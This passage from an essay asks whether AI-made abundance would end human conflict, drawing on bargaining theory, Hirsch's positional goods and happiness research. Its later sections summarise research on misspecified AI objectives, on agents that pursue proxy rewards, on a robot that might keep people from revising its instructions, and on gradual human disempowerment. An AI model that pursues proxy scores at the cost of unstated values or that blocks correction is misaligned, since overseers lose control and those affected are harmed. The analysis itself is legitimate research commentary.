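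They also don't expect people to converge on the same values. People with very different outlooks now agree that health and wealth are important, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have secured them, they will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want to turn life into undifferentiated bliss, which might appall someone who values fulfilling people's wishes. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction could have taken them very far apart.

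They propose trade as the answer to both problems. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob can agree to recycle if Annie agrees to stop littering, and each will think the world has improved, even though neither has changed the other's mind. On a larger scale, people with ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way while a minority who want as much total happiness as possible take the other galaxies within reach. Each group could then get nearly everything it wanted.

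Sometimes the groups wouldn't have to divide the resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could use the same resources to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

The gains from trade are smallest when two groups each want all available resources used in exactly their way. Similar groups can find it harder to trade than dissimilar ones. Two people who think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, may have little to offer each other, since neither accepts worship of both. Either could probably make a better bargain with an environmentalist.

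The timing of the bargain also matters. If people negotiated now, many of them could get most of what they want from goods that add much less value as people get more of them. Once people are very rich, Forethought argues, they may care mainly about wants that grow in proportion to their resources, which would make them much harder to satisfy. This is a problem for Altman's plan of getting rich first and then considering new policies, because a richer society would have more possible compromises but its members may be less willing to accept them.

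Threats could spoil the trades that remain. Suppose Bob cares deeply about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. He would consider either outcome worse than if she had never existed.

Abundance doesn't obviously protect against this, since Alice would have more resources to carry out her threat and Bob would have more for her to extort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value if terrible things weigh more heavily than good ones. They add that people with good values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people who do. They say they haven't studied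 the question closely and aren't sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable.

Trade can also fail without threats, because a majority might ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who believes pleasure is the only good could argue that these laws prohibit the best things money can buy.

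### Promises that nobody can trust

Even where a good bargain exists, the parties may not reach it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from the puzzle of why two sides fight when both would do better to agree on the war's likely result and avoid the losses of fighting.

In Fearon's example, two people have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a war is worth $30 on average to each. Any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. If the parties dislike risk, the range is wider and would exist even if war cost nothing.

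Rational parties might still fight if they couldn't divide what they were fighting over. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because people can offer money, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with building contracts. He mentions abortion as a possible, though not wholly convincing, exception in domestic politics. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range still exists even when an issue is indivisible. But few people on either side of the dispute over assisted dying would accept a coin toss, even if Powell is right in theory.

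Secrets are a more serious obstacle. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Russia refused to compromise because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than they realised. Japan couldn't correct their mistake by announcing its strength, since they would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder. A larger surplus doesn't remove the incentive to bluff, and a party that overestimates its chances may think it has passed even a 90% threshold.

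Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which arises when parties can't trust each other to keep a promise once power shifts. He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

The same thing can happen to the $100 if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. Attacking is then worth $55 on average, after the $20 cost, so each side must receive at least $55 to accept peace. That requires $110, and there is only $100 to divide, so no deal can hold. The same would be true if the pot were a hundred times larger and the cost of war rose in proportion. If the cost stayed at $20, peace would be even harder to reach, because war would cost so little compared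 with the prize.

These sums treat every dollar as equally valuable. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last, and a failed seizure still leaves a party with 1, abundance can solve the gunslingers' problem. A 75% chance of success makes seizing worthwhile when the total is 10, but not when it is 1,000. Each party could then leave the other alone out of self-interest, without a sheriff.

That solution stops working if one party expects to become overwhelmingly strong. Suppose two countries are evenly matched today, but one will soon have AI systems that let it take everything without risk. That country promises to share the coming 1,000 equally. The weaker country cannot enforce the promise later, so it may prefer to fight now, while it still has an even chance. Both countries would be better off with the equal split.

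If the weaker country values extra resources less the more it has, the promise it has to trust is also smaller. It would choose any certain amount above 32 over an even chance of 1,000 or 1, so it only has to trust its rival to leave it about 3% of the total. With a total of 10, it would need nearly a third. (If its wants grew in proportion to its resources, it would need about half in both cases.) This seems to be the optimists' best reply to Fearon. The stronger country would gain little by breaking such a small promise, but nothing would stop it, so the weaker country would have to rely on "epsilon-magnanimity", its rival's willingness to give up a tiny share of its resources.

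It is less clear how often this causes wars. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse, and finds that even in July 1914 leaders didn't believe that one side would want to attack no matter what was agreed. He considers fear of a rising rival a more common cause, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But in a later paper, *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, he acknowledges that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is awkward for the theory that the parties kept fighting because they couldn't trust any deal.

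Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problems. The optimists expect AI to bring enormous growth within a few years, and countries and companies are unlikely to all grow at the same rate. So the rapid growth that makes the surplus large enough to deter a fight could also make promises to share it harder to believe.

Several writers hope that AI will provide the missing enforcement. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts ironclad, and 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes AI systems that could impartially check each side's compliance. Drexler would rather make enforcement unnecessary by building weapons systems that can defend but not attack. He says that one party's greater resources would then not have to threaten another's security, although his essay doesn't argue this in detail.

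These proposals could work, but the parties would need them before the balance of power shifted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They expect human decisions to lag behind the technology. If the century from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten years, they note, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

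Bostrom and colleagues warn that such rapid change could also weaken existing agreements. Drexler therefore wants diplomats and researchers to draft the deals in advance, so that governments can adopt them when events discredit their old plans. Governments would have to sign while each side still had roughly its original 1, and before anyone could be sure who would win.

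## The critics' case: growth cannot multiply rank, place and status

A bargain over a surplus helps only if the surplus contains what people want, and it might not contain enough penthouses. In April 2026, after Musk had again proposed government cheques for people who lose their jobs to AI, a user of his social network X asked who would get the penthouse if money meant nothing. Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today's, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* (2026).

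He is right about much of what makes a penthouse pleasant. Robots could build everyone a large flat with high ceilings and a marble bathroom, 60 storeys up. But suppose 100 families all want the top floor of the only tower beside a city's park. A builder with unlimited robots could give every family a top floor by putting up 99 more towers of the same height. But then no family would live above the others, the towers would obstruct one another's views, and most would stand some distance from the park because space beside it is limited. If every family then asked for 20 more floors, the robots could add them, but each family would be no higher relative to its neighbours than before.

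So Musk's answer works for a family that wanted space, height and good fittings, which builders can copy, but not for one that wanted to be above everyone else or to live on that particular site.

### Hirsch's two economies

The economist Fred Hirsch (1976) argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of his book *Social Limits to Growth*, that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership. A few years earlier, the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists and economists, had warned that the world would run into physical limits, but Hirsch thought social limits would arrive sooner.

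Hirsch began by dividing the economy in two. The material economy produces things that people can keep making with less and less work, without loss of quality. The positional economy covers whatever is scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or gets crowded as more people use it. In *Social Limits to Growth*, a short piece on the fortieth anniversary of Hirsch's book of the same name, Lucas and Jackson (2017) give an apple as an example of a material good, and a beautiful view, a famous painting and a position of leadership as examples of positional goods.

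Hirsch coined the term "positional good" but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that he meant any scarce good whose supply can't be increased much without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. This includes status goods, such as the house at the top of the town's hill, but also other goods. Nature or history fixes the supply of some, such as fine landscapes and paintings by dead masters. Some are enjoyed because other people lack them, so making more spoils them. Others are enjoyed for themselves but spoiled by crowding, as when many travellers find the same previously undiscovered beach.

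The wider meaning makes Hirsch's argument much harder to dismiss as a complaint about vanity. Someone who wants a house by the sea only for the swimming, and doesn't care what the neighbours own, still has to compete for it.

This competition grows as people get richer, because material goods take up a smaller share of their income. Suppose a town sells ten plots beside a lake to the ten highest bidders. The price will be roughly what the eleventh-richest household can pay, since the winners only need to outbid it. That household earns 10 and spends 8 on food, clothes and housing, so it can bid 2. Then every income in town rises tenfold. The household now earns 100 but has use for only 20 worth of material goods, so it can bid 80 if it wants the lake badly enough. If it does, the price of a plot rises 40-fold, and the same ten households live by the lake.

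Once people have enough bread, they have more money left to bid against each other for rank, place and status. Satiation, which the optimists expect to end disputes, therefore makes this dispute more expensive.

Hirsch finally argues that this competition leads to frustration. At an income of 10, the eleventh household may never have thought about living by the lake. At 100, it can imagine living there but still can't do so. An auction doesn't destroy anything, since the extra money goes to whoever sold the land, but people may give up evenings and weekends to earn enough to keep bidding. Hirsch called this the rat race at the level of society.

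Competition for jobs can be more wasteful than competition for land. Suppose ten candidates want three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If every candidate studies for another three years, the same three people get the jobs, and the group has spent 30 more years studying without changing the result. Suburbs show the same problem without any bidding. Families move to the edge of the city for quiet and open fields, until the next suburb is built and cuts them off from the fields. Each decision was sensible when the student or family made it, but its benefit depended on others not doing the same.

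In *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 review for Harvard's student newspaper, J. Wyatt Emerich compared competition for rank, place and status to a crowd at a circus. One man stands on tiptoe to see better, then everyone else does too, and they all end up with the same view as before and sore calves.

Hirsch therefore expected quarrels over distribution to return. People could worry less about who got how much while growth was giving nearly everyone more of what they wanted, but not once they wanted things that growth couldn't supply. He feared that Hobbesian strife would displace the harmony of interests that Adam Smith described. Whether rich countries did become more quarrelsome is a separate, historical question, but his reasoning explains how abundance could shift conflict to the things growth can't supply instead of ending it.

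### How far the argument goes

Hirsch described competition for positional goods as a zero-sum game. Tyssedal points out that this is only roughly correct. A suburb can usually take a few more houses without losing its character, and a city can relieve a crowded road by building another. The contest for jobs, however, is worse than zero-sum, because the candidates use up years of their lives competing.

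Education isn't a pure case either, because people learn things. Hirsch's son Donald makes this point in *Note Biografiche*, reflections he and his brother Philip wrote about 25 years after the book. If a modern economy needs a broadly educated workforce, wider schooling can make everyone more prosperous, even while employers use degrees to sort applicants. In the example of the ten candidates, the three years aren't wasted if all ten become better at the jobs they get.

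Emerich objected that Hirsch would struggle to persuade poor people that they really want status, when they want heating, decent food and a way to get to work. Emerich thought it much easier for someone who lacks nothing to say that goods don't bring happiness. This is a good objection to some of Hirsch's followers but a weaker one to Hirsch, who thought people turn to positional goods only after meeting their basic needs. It does limit where Hirsch's argument applies, because if AI gave a poor country what a rich one has today, most of the gain would be in goods that can be multiplied.

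Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, took Hirsch's central assertion to be that growth is only inflation in the price of scarce positional goods. That would be far too strong. In the lake example, the eleventh household has 20 worth of material goods where it used to have 8, and it keeps them after losing the auction. Timothy Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are inherently limited in supply but thinks Hirsch draws needlessly gloomy conclusions from this. Not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but a society where those are the main disappointments has done rather well.

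This seems right about welfare. But the abundance claim is about conflict, and people who are doing rather well can still fight over Harvard.

### If everything else were free

One thought experiment takes Musk's premise to its limit by imagining a machine that makes any object, and performs nearly any service, at no cost. At first only some people have one, and then everybody does. What would people still want from each other?

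People couldn't show off with anything that machines make for everyone. A pair of designer trainers that costs hundreds of euros today would impress nobody if every child could print the same pair. If people still cared about their standing, they would have to show it with something machines couldn't produce, most obviously another person's time, since each of us has only 24 hours a day. Demand would therefore shift to hand-sewn shirts, live performances and human waiters, even where the machine's version was just as good or better.

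This has already happened on a small scale. Machines have long made furniture and clothes more cheaply than people can, and the handmade versions have become luxuries. Buyers even like small flaws, because they show that a person did the work.

People would probably still use money in this world, contrary to Musk's forecast for 2036. A tailor whose machine supplies everything else would have little reason to spend a week on a stranger's coat unless she got something scarce in return, mostly other people's time. She might want a singer at her wedding, but the singer may not need a coat, so they would need money or a substitute for it. Inequality would also remain, since far more people would want an hour with a famous singer than with an average one.

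AI also can't change the fact that every hour of human service someone receives is an hour someone else has to give. A household can have a full-time human butler only if another adult works full-time as one. On average, then, people can't receive more service than they give. The economist Roy Harrod made a similar observation in 1958, which Hirsch drew on. According to Tyssedal, Harrod used "oligarchic wealth" to mean satisfactions that a minority can have but the majority never could, such as mansions that need a large staff. Robot butlers would make the service available to everyone, but not the experience of employing people.

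The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, likewise expects spending to shift towards human involvement and exclusivity as AI makes other things cheap. This is one of the more hopeful forecasts for workers, because people will still pay one another. Altman relies on similar demand when he predicts that people will keep making things for each other. Imas's forecast is less hopeful for anyone who expects abundance to end rivalry, because customers will be paying partly for the fact that other people can't have what they buy.

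Both arguments assume that people will keep using purchases to show their standing. If goods were free, status could instead depend on skill, charm or number of followers, none of which requires hiring anyone. That would reduce demand for human waiters, but still only one person could rank first on each measure.

### What people say they would choose

Surveys can partly measure how much people care about rank. In *Is more always better?*, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000; in the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so you can buy twice as much in the second. About half of respondents chose the first world.

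Respondents cared most about their position relative to others when asked about attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holiday time. If that pattern is general, AI could give many people more free time without causing much competition over it.

The half of respondents who gave the "positional" answer, preferring the first world, could still gain from general growth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the logarithm of her own income plus some weight, *b*, times the logarithm of the ratio between her income and other people's. Moving from the first world to the second doubles her income but halves the ratio twice, from 2 to ½, so she prefers the first world whenever *b* is more than ½. If everyone then became 100 times richer, the ratio would stay the same and her own income would rise, so she would be better off. Only someone who cared solely about the ratio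 would gain nothing, and she would give the same survey answer as someone whose *b* is 0.6.

The question was also hypothetical, it offered incomes that were ordinary for the time, and its respondents were not representative of people in general. The answers don't show whether someone who would give up $50,000 to be ahead of the neighbours would refuse to give up a cure for cancer, or would care about rank even more once nothing else was missing.

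### Does happiness stop rising with income?

Studies of happiness use people's real incomes instead of imagined ones. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau in data from a phone app that asked more than 33,000 employed American adults at random moments how they felt. He and Kahneman then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they concluded that happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income for most people. They found a plateau only among the least happy fifth or so, whose happiness stopped improving at around $100,000.

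This doesn't fit the idea that wants run out at a comfortable middle-class income. But the effect is small. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher in households with incomes of $250,000 than in those with $15,000, or roughly 1.2 points for each doubling of income. If the trend continued, multiplying someone's income by 100 would add about eight points.

There are two reasons to distrust that extrapolation. It goes well past the data, which are sparse among the rich and offer little evidence about incomes in the tens of millions. More seriously for the abundance claim, the study compares people who live in the same country at the same time, so an American on $250,000 has more money than one on $15,000 and also ranks far above him. Some of the five points may come from rank. If AI makes everyone 100 times richer together, nobody's rank changes, and that part of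 the gain won't appear. The study doesn't measure how large that part is, so the effect of general abundance could be anywhere from very little to nearly the full eight points.

### What happened to the price of land

House prices give the longest record of how people spend extra money when something is scarce. *No Price Like Home*, by Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger (2017), assembles annual house prices for 14 advanced economies back to 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices were roughly flat until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose strongly. The paper splits the price of a house into the cost of rebuilding it and the price of the land under it, and attributes about 80% of the rise since the Second World War to land.

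Hirsch would have expected the second half of that record. Builders can add more buildings but not more land where people want to live, so most of the increase went to land. This also suggests a limit to what construction robots could do for Musk's penthouses. If land makes up half the price of a flat, free construction would halve the price, but buyers may well spend some of their savings bidding up the land.

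The first half of the record fits the optimists' view better. Incomes in these countries grew a great deal between 1870 and 1950, but house prices didn't. One explanation Knoll and colleagues discuss is that railways and other cheap transport opened up so much new land that supply kept pace with demand. Something similar could happen again if self-driving cars let people sleep on the way to work, or if fewer people had to go to work.

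The figures also don't distinguish land that is scarce by nature from land that is scarce because planning rules forbid building on it. Where the rules are the problem, a city could have more homes by changing them, with or without AI. Residents often oppose this, and the dispute is as much about what should be permitted as about who gets how much.

### Researchers who reject growth as the aim

Hirsch did not oppose growth itself, but his work has been very influential among people who do. Post-growth researchers hold that wealthy countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim directly at wellbeing, fairness and a stable environment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI, arguing that developers who build AI inside an economy devoted to endless growth can hardly expect it to serve human wellbeing.

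Post-growth researchers reject GDP as a target for three reasons: economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and growth in wealthy countries has already been slowing.

The last reason may no longer hold once transformative AI arrives, as O'Neill and colleagues partly concede when they discuss forecasts of explosive growth. The first reason would then become more pressing. They expect increased production to cancel out any savings from greater efficiency, because a company that makes its factory more efficient usually produces more.

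Only the article's claim about income bears on conflict, and the article states it without testing it. Killingsworth and colleagues' results count against a strict version of the claim, although an average gain of about a point per doubling of income could be called "little". If the claim were true, it would help the optimists, because it would mean that people can have enough at an income that many in rich countries passed long ago, without AI. But those people are still competing, as Hirsch would have predicted.

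Some post-growth writers care about status contests mainly because of the damage they cause. CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?* cites the economist Robert Frank on "luxury fever", in which the rich use up a huge share of national resources to stay ahead of one another. It presents this as a bigger problem now that countries need to limit carbon emissions and protect wildlife.

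A cap on resource use, one remedy that O'Neill and colleagues favour, would also enlarge the positional economy. Donald Hirsch noticed that once governments strictly limit carbon emissions, the right to emit becomes a good in fixed supply, and somebody has to decide who gets it. He considered giving everyone an equal share and letting them trade. Poorer people would probably sell theirs, since they have more pressing uses for the money, and he wasn't sure whether that mattered. The cap may well be worth having, but protecting the environment this way creates a new tradeoff.

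### What the optimists can answer

Each ranking has room for only a few people at the top, but a society can create more rankings. Suppose that 1% of people count as outstanding in each pursuit, and that skill in one is unrelated to skill in another. With 50 pursuits, about 39% of people would be outstanding in at least one, and with 200, about 87% would be. People with free time and cheap equipment could support an enormous number of choirs, chess leagues and gardening shows. Most people also care far more about their standing among friends and colleagues than in the world at large.

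This is probably the best reply to Hirsch on status, and it depends on abundance, because a person who works 60 hours a week has little time for the choir. But people also rank the contests themselves, and the winner of a village chess league knows that the world champion has won a more prestigious one. The same talents also help in different contests, so some people would come top in several and others in none. More contests would ease the shortage of esteem but probably wouldn't end it.

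Technology can also provide substitutes. On Tyssedal's reading, a good belongs to Hirsch's positional economy only if nothing else will do nearly as well, so each close substitute removes a good from it. Philip Hirsch, who lives in Sydney, says he can't afford a view of the harbour, "even on tiptoe". A convincing virtual harbour outside every window might satisfy him and many others who like looking at the water. It wouldn't satisfy a buyer who wants the real harbour, or who enjoys having what others can't.

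Donald Hirsch recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put its course materials online for anyone to use, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Millions of people can now learn physics for free, which is a large gain, but the number of places at MIT and the reasons to compete for them stayed the same. An AI tutor would presumably widen access to learning even further and still leave that competition in place.

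The process can also run in reverse, turning ordinary goods such as children's toys into marks of position. Donald Hirsch reports that between 1968 and 1995 the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on toys, while the poorest fifth hardly increased theirs. By 1995 the richest fifth were spending about seven times as much as the poorest. Part of that gap reflects unequal incomes, but Hirsch suggests that a few minutes in a school playground would convince any doubter that toys are positional.

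Finally, people can compete for rank without violence. Two bidders for a penthouse may dislike each other, but the loser still has a good flat. Keynes argued in *The General Theory* (1936) that it is better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens, and that the chance to make money could divert dangerous ambitions into fairly harmless ones. By that standard, a society that competes over trainers and choir solos has made progress. The earlier calculation about sharing and seizing also suggests that rivalry can stay peaceful, at least where a failed attacker would lose a comfortable life.

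Keynes's argument works for prizes that give the winner no power over the loser. Someone who fails to get the lakeside plot can ignore whoever did, but someone who loses an election, or a struggle for control of a company whose machines everyone depends on, has to live with the winner's decisions. Such positions are as fixed in number as lakeside plots, and a choir prize is a poor substitute for one.

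## The further objection: AI creates new things to lose

Some critics worry more about AI threatening things that most people have never had to compete for than about what was already scarce, such as lakeside plots and mayoralties. One is bargaining power, which Amodei warned ordinary people could lose if machines did the work. Another is human control of the institutions people have built. AI could also add new claimants if some digital minds turn out to have interests of their own. On this view, greater capability lets a society produce more, but it also puts at risk things that were safe only because people were needed.

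### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides the formal core of this objection. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a powerful robot. The robot then changes the world to raise a score that depends only on the attributes described.

They assume that all the attributes draw on shared resources. A state of the world, *s*, is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Once the robot reaches C(*s*) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

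If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the description will therefore be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise something in the description, so it would not have settled yet. The robot doesn't need to be hostile to the missing attribute for this to happen.

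Their example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The designer wants to maximize the sum of the four, but users' limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than wellbeing, so the designer describes only those two.

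Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the robot shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the robot's score is still rising, so the robot continues. If none of the four can fall below zero, it stops when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two have reached zero. The total is then about 14, lower than at the start.

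Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must have a very low floor. So leaving something out isn't always a disaster. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which pushing a measure to extremes keeps helping the real goal from cases in which it stops helping or does harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further pushing remains useful if an extremely high score more often comes from a very good outcome than from a very large error in the measure.

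The outcome also depends on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless someone specifies its objective in astronomical detail, while a brief objective can still do good if the agent is weak enough. The feed behaves similarly, since a weaker robot that stopped halfway would have left the designer with 20.

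None of this yet tests the abundance argument, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the resource limit fixed, while the optimists expect AI to raise it. If the feed's limit rose a hundredfold, to 10,000, the robot would finish with about 71 each of revenue and engagement. The total would be 141, far above the original 16, but diversity and wellbeing would still be zero. A designer who simply adds up the four numbers would see a large improvement, but users who think no amount of revenue makes up for a miserable community would disagree.

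### One per cent of a larger budget

Suppose a town planner divides a budget between factory output and care for residents who can't work. If she gives care no weight, she spends everything on output, and those residents get nothing, however large the budget is.

Now suppose she gives care a weight of 1% and treats it as an imperfect substitute for output, so she always wants some of each. Economists often represent this with a Cobb-Douglas function, here output<sup>0.99</sup> × care<sup>0.01</sup>. A planner with these preferences spends 1% of any budget on care, so the amount of care rises from 0.1 to 10 as the town gets richer.

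But she could also keep the 1% weight and treat output and care as perfect substitutes, so that her score is 0.99 × output + 0.01 × care. Each unit of spending then adds 0.99 to her score if it goes to output and 0.01 if it goes to care. However large her budget, she buys only output, and the residents get no more care than if she had given it no weight.

The table adds two planners for whom only one good has diminishing returns. One maximises ln(output) + 0.01 × care, and the other maximises output + 0.01 × ln(care).

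| How the planner values care | Care from a budget of 10 | Care from a budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |
| 1% weight, imperfect substitute for output | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1% weight, perfect substitute for output | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly, and only output has diminishing returns | 0 | 900 |
| Slightly, and only care has diminishing returns | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A larger frontier therefore helps a value only if the chooser gives it the right kind of weight. Bostrom and colleagues hoped that a very rich state would need only a trace of generosity. That works for the planner who always sets aside 1%, and very well for the one who tires of output after the first 100 units. It fails for a planner who would always give up care for a little more output. A firm with rivals, or a state in an arms race, may be forced into similar preferences because it has to produce more than its competitor, however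 much it already produces.

A reward can also give weight to the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate stage on the way to a goal. If the intermediate stage carries even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent does best by staying there, because reaching the goal would commit it to a very long period without reward. Similarly, a planner who earned a small bonus for every care home she opened might keep opening homes and never staff them.

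Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that is missing from its description, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. Constitutional rights similarly protect free speech even when restricting it would help the economy. The second is for the person to revise the description regularly, adding whatever she currently cares about most, much as voters do at elections. The second repair works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from revising its instructions. A century of progress in a decade would make it hard to keep change slow enough, and several writers fear that people would also lose the power to revise the instructions.

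### When states and firms stop needing people

L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, asks why modern states treat their citizens as well as they do. He mentions moral change since the Enlightenment and the wealth that made help affordable, but he puts most weight on self-interest. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed skilled workers and inventive scientists to be strong, which has given them reasons to educate people and allow them some freedom. AI that replaced human labour would add to that wealth but remove much of the state's self-interest in treating people well. People would then have to rely on the benevolence of the state or of whoever owned the AI.

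He doesn't predict hunger. He estimates that if American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on gifts to foreigners, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold, or 16 doublings, before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. At one doubling every six months, that would take eight years.

L Rudolf L worries that people without capital would no longer be able to change anything. Today, money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin was far better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it easily. If investors could copy the best AI engineer as often as they liked, money would buy results more reliably than ever, and a gifted outsider would have little to offer them. In his best case, society would resemble Norway, but much richer, more unequal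 and almost completely static.

His prediction of a frozen hierarchy may be too strong. Once AI makes labour cheap, profits should move to whatever is still scarce, perhaps energy or minerals, and the people who own those may not be the ones who are rich now. But a change in which owners are rich wouldn't help someone who has only her labour to sell.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) writes that European elites transferred wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food. Human-level AI could end this dependence, and Carvalho expects that elites would then have no material reason to support a basic income or public schools. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely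 but catastrophic outcome.

He gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today it hires workers, sells cars and pays tax at several points. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land, sewed its clothes and cleaned its house, it could stop buying and selling, and the government would have few transactions left to tax. The example probably exaggerates how far the rich would withdraw, since they would still want lakeside plots and other things that only someone else could sell them. The argument about dependence would hold even if a few companies didn't control AI. If anyone could run an advanced system cheaply, the leading companies would lose much of their power to threaten customers, but employers still wouldn't need workers.

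Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most general version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people keep institutions roughly in line with human interests visibly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being indispensable. The second way is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society that didn't need its people.

States depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. A government that lives on taxes from human work has a reason to keep its people healthy and productive. Soldiers and police officers come from the population they control and can refuse orders. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. AI could take over much of this work, and the government could then ignore its citizens with fewer consequences.

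No one has to plan this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company whose managers check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI systems decide, and that a state faces similar pressure from its rivals. Each company or state would be acting sensibly given what the others were doing.

People might still become richer during this process. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people's wealth grows but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 20 of it on rent and energy. If rent and energy become ten times as expensive while everything else becomes free, the household would need 200 to live as before, so it can afford only half the housing and energy it used to have.

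Government payments could prevent that, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that if taxes on AI funded everyone's income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their work.

The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments rely mainly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and an accurate account supports the objection better. Most Saudis live comfortably but have very little say in how their country is run, which is roughly what relative disempowerment would look like. Norway also has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. These cases suggest that a windfall need not destroy democratic institutions but may not create them either. They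 can't show what would happen in a state that needed no human soldiers or officials, because no such state has existed.

### Minds with claims of their own

Nobody knows whether AI systems will ever have interests that matter morally, and people disagree about how to find out. If AI systems do come to have such interests, the data centres that produce abundance will also produce new beings with a claim to a share of it. Suppose a town's 100 residents split a budget of 1,000 equally, so each gets 10. If the town then has to count 9,900 digital minds equally, each share falls to 0.1, and the budget would have to grow a hundredfold to restore the original share.

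Votes would be harder to share than money. Giving every copy of a digital mind a vote could let whoever ran the data centre win an election by making more copies overnight, but giving them no votes might exclude most of the beings the town's decisions affect. This value conflict over who counts, like the dispute over assisted dying, could arise only in a town rich enough to have the technology.

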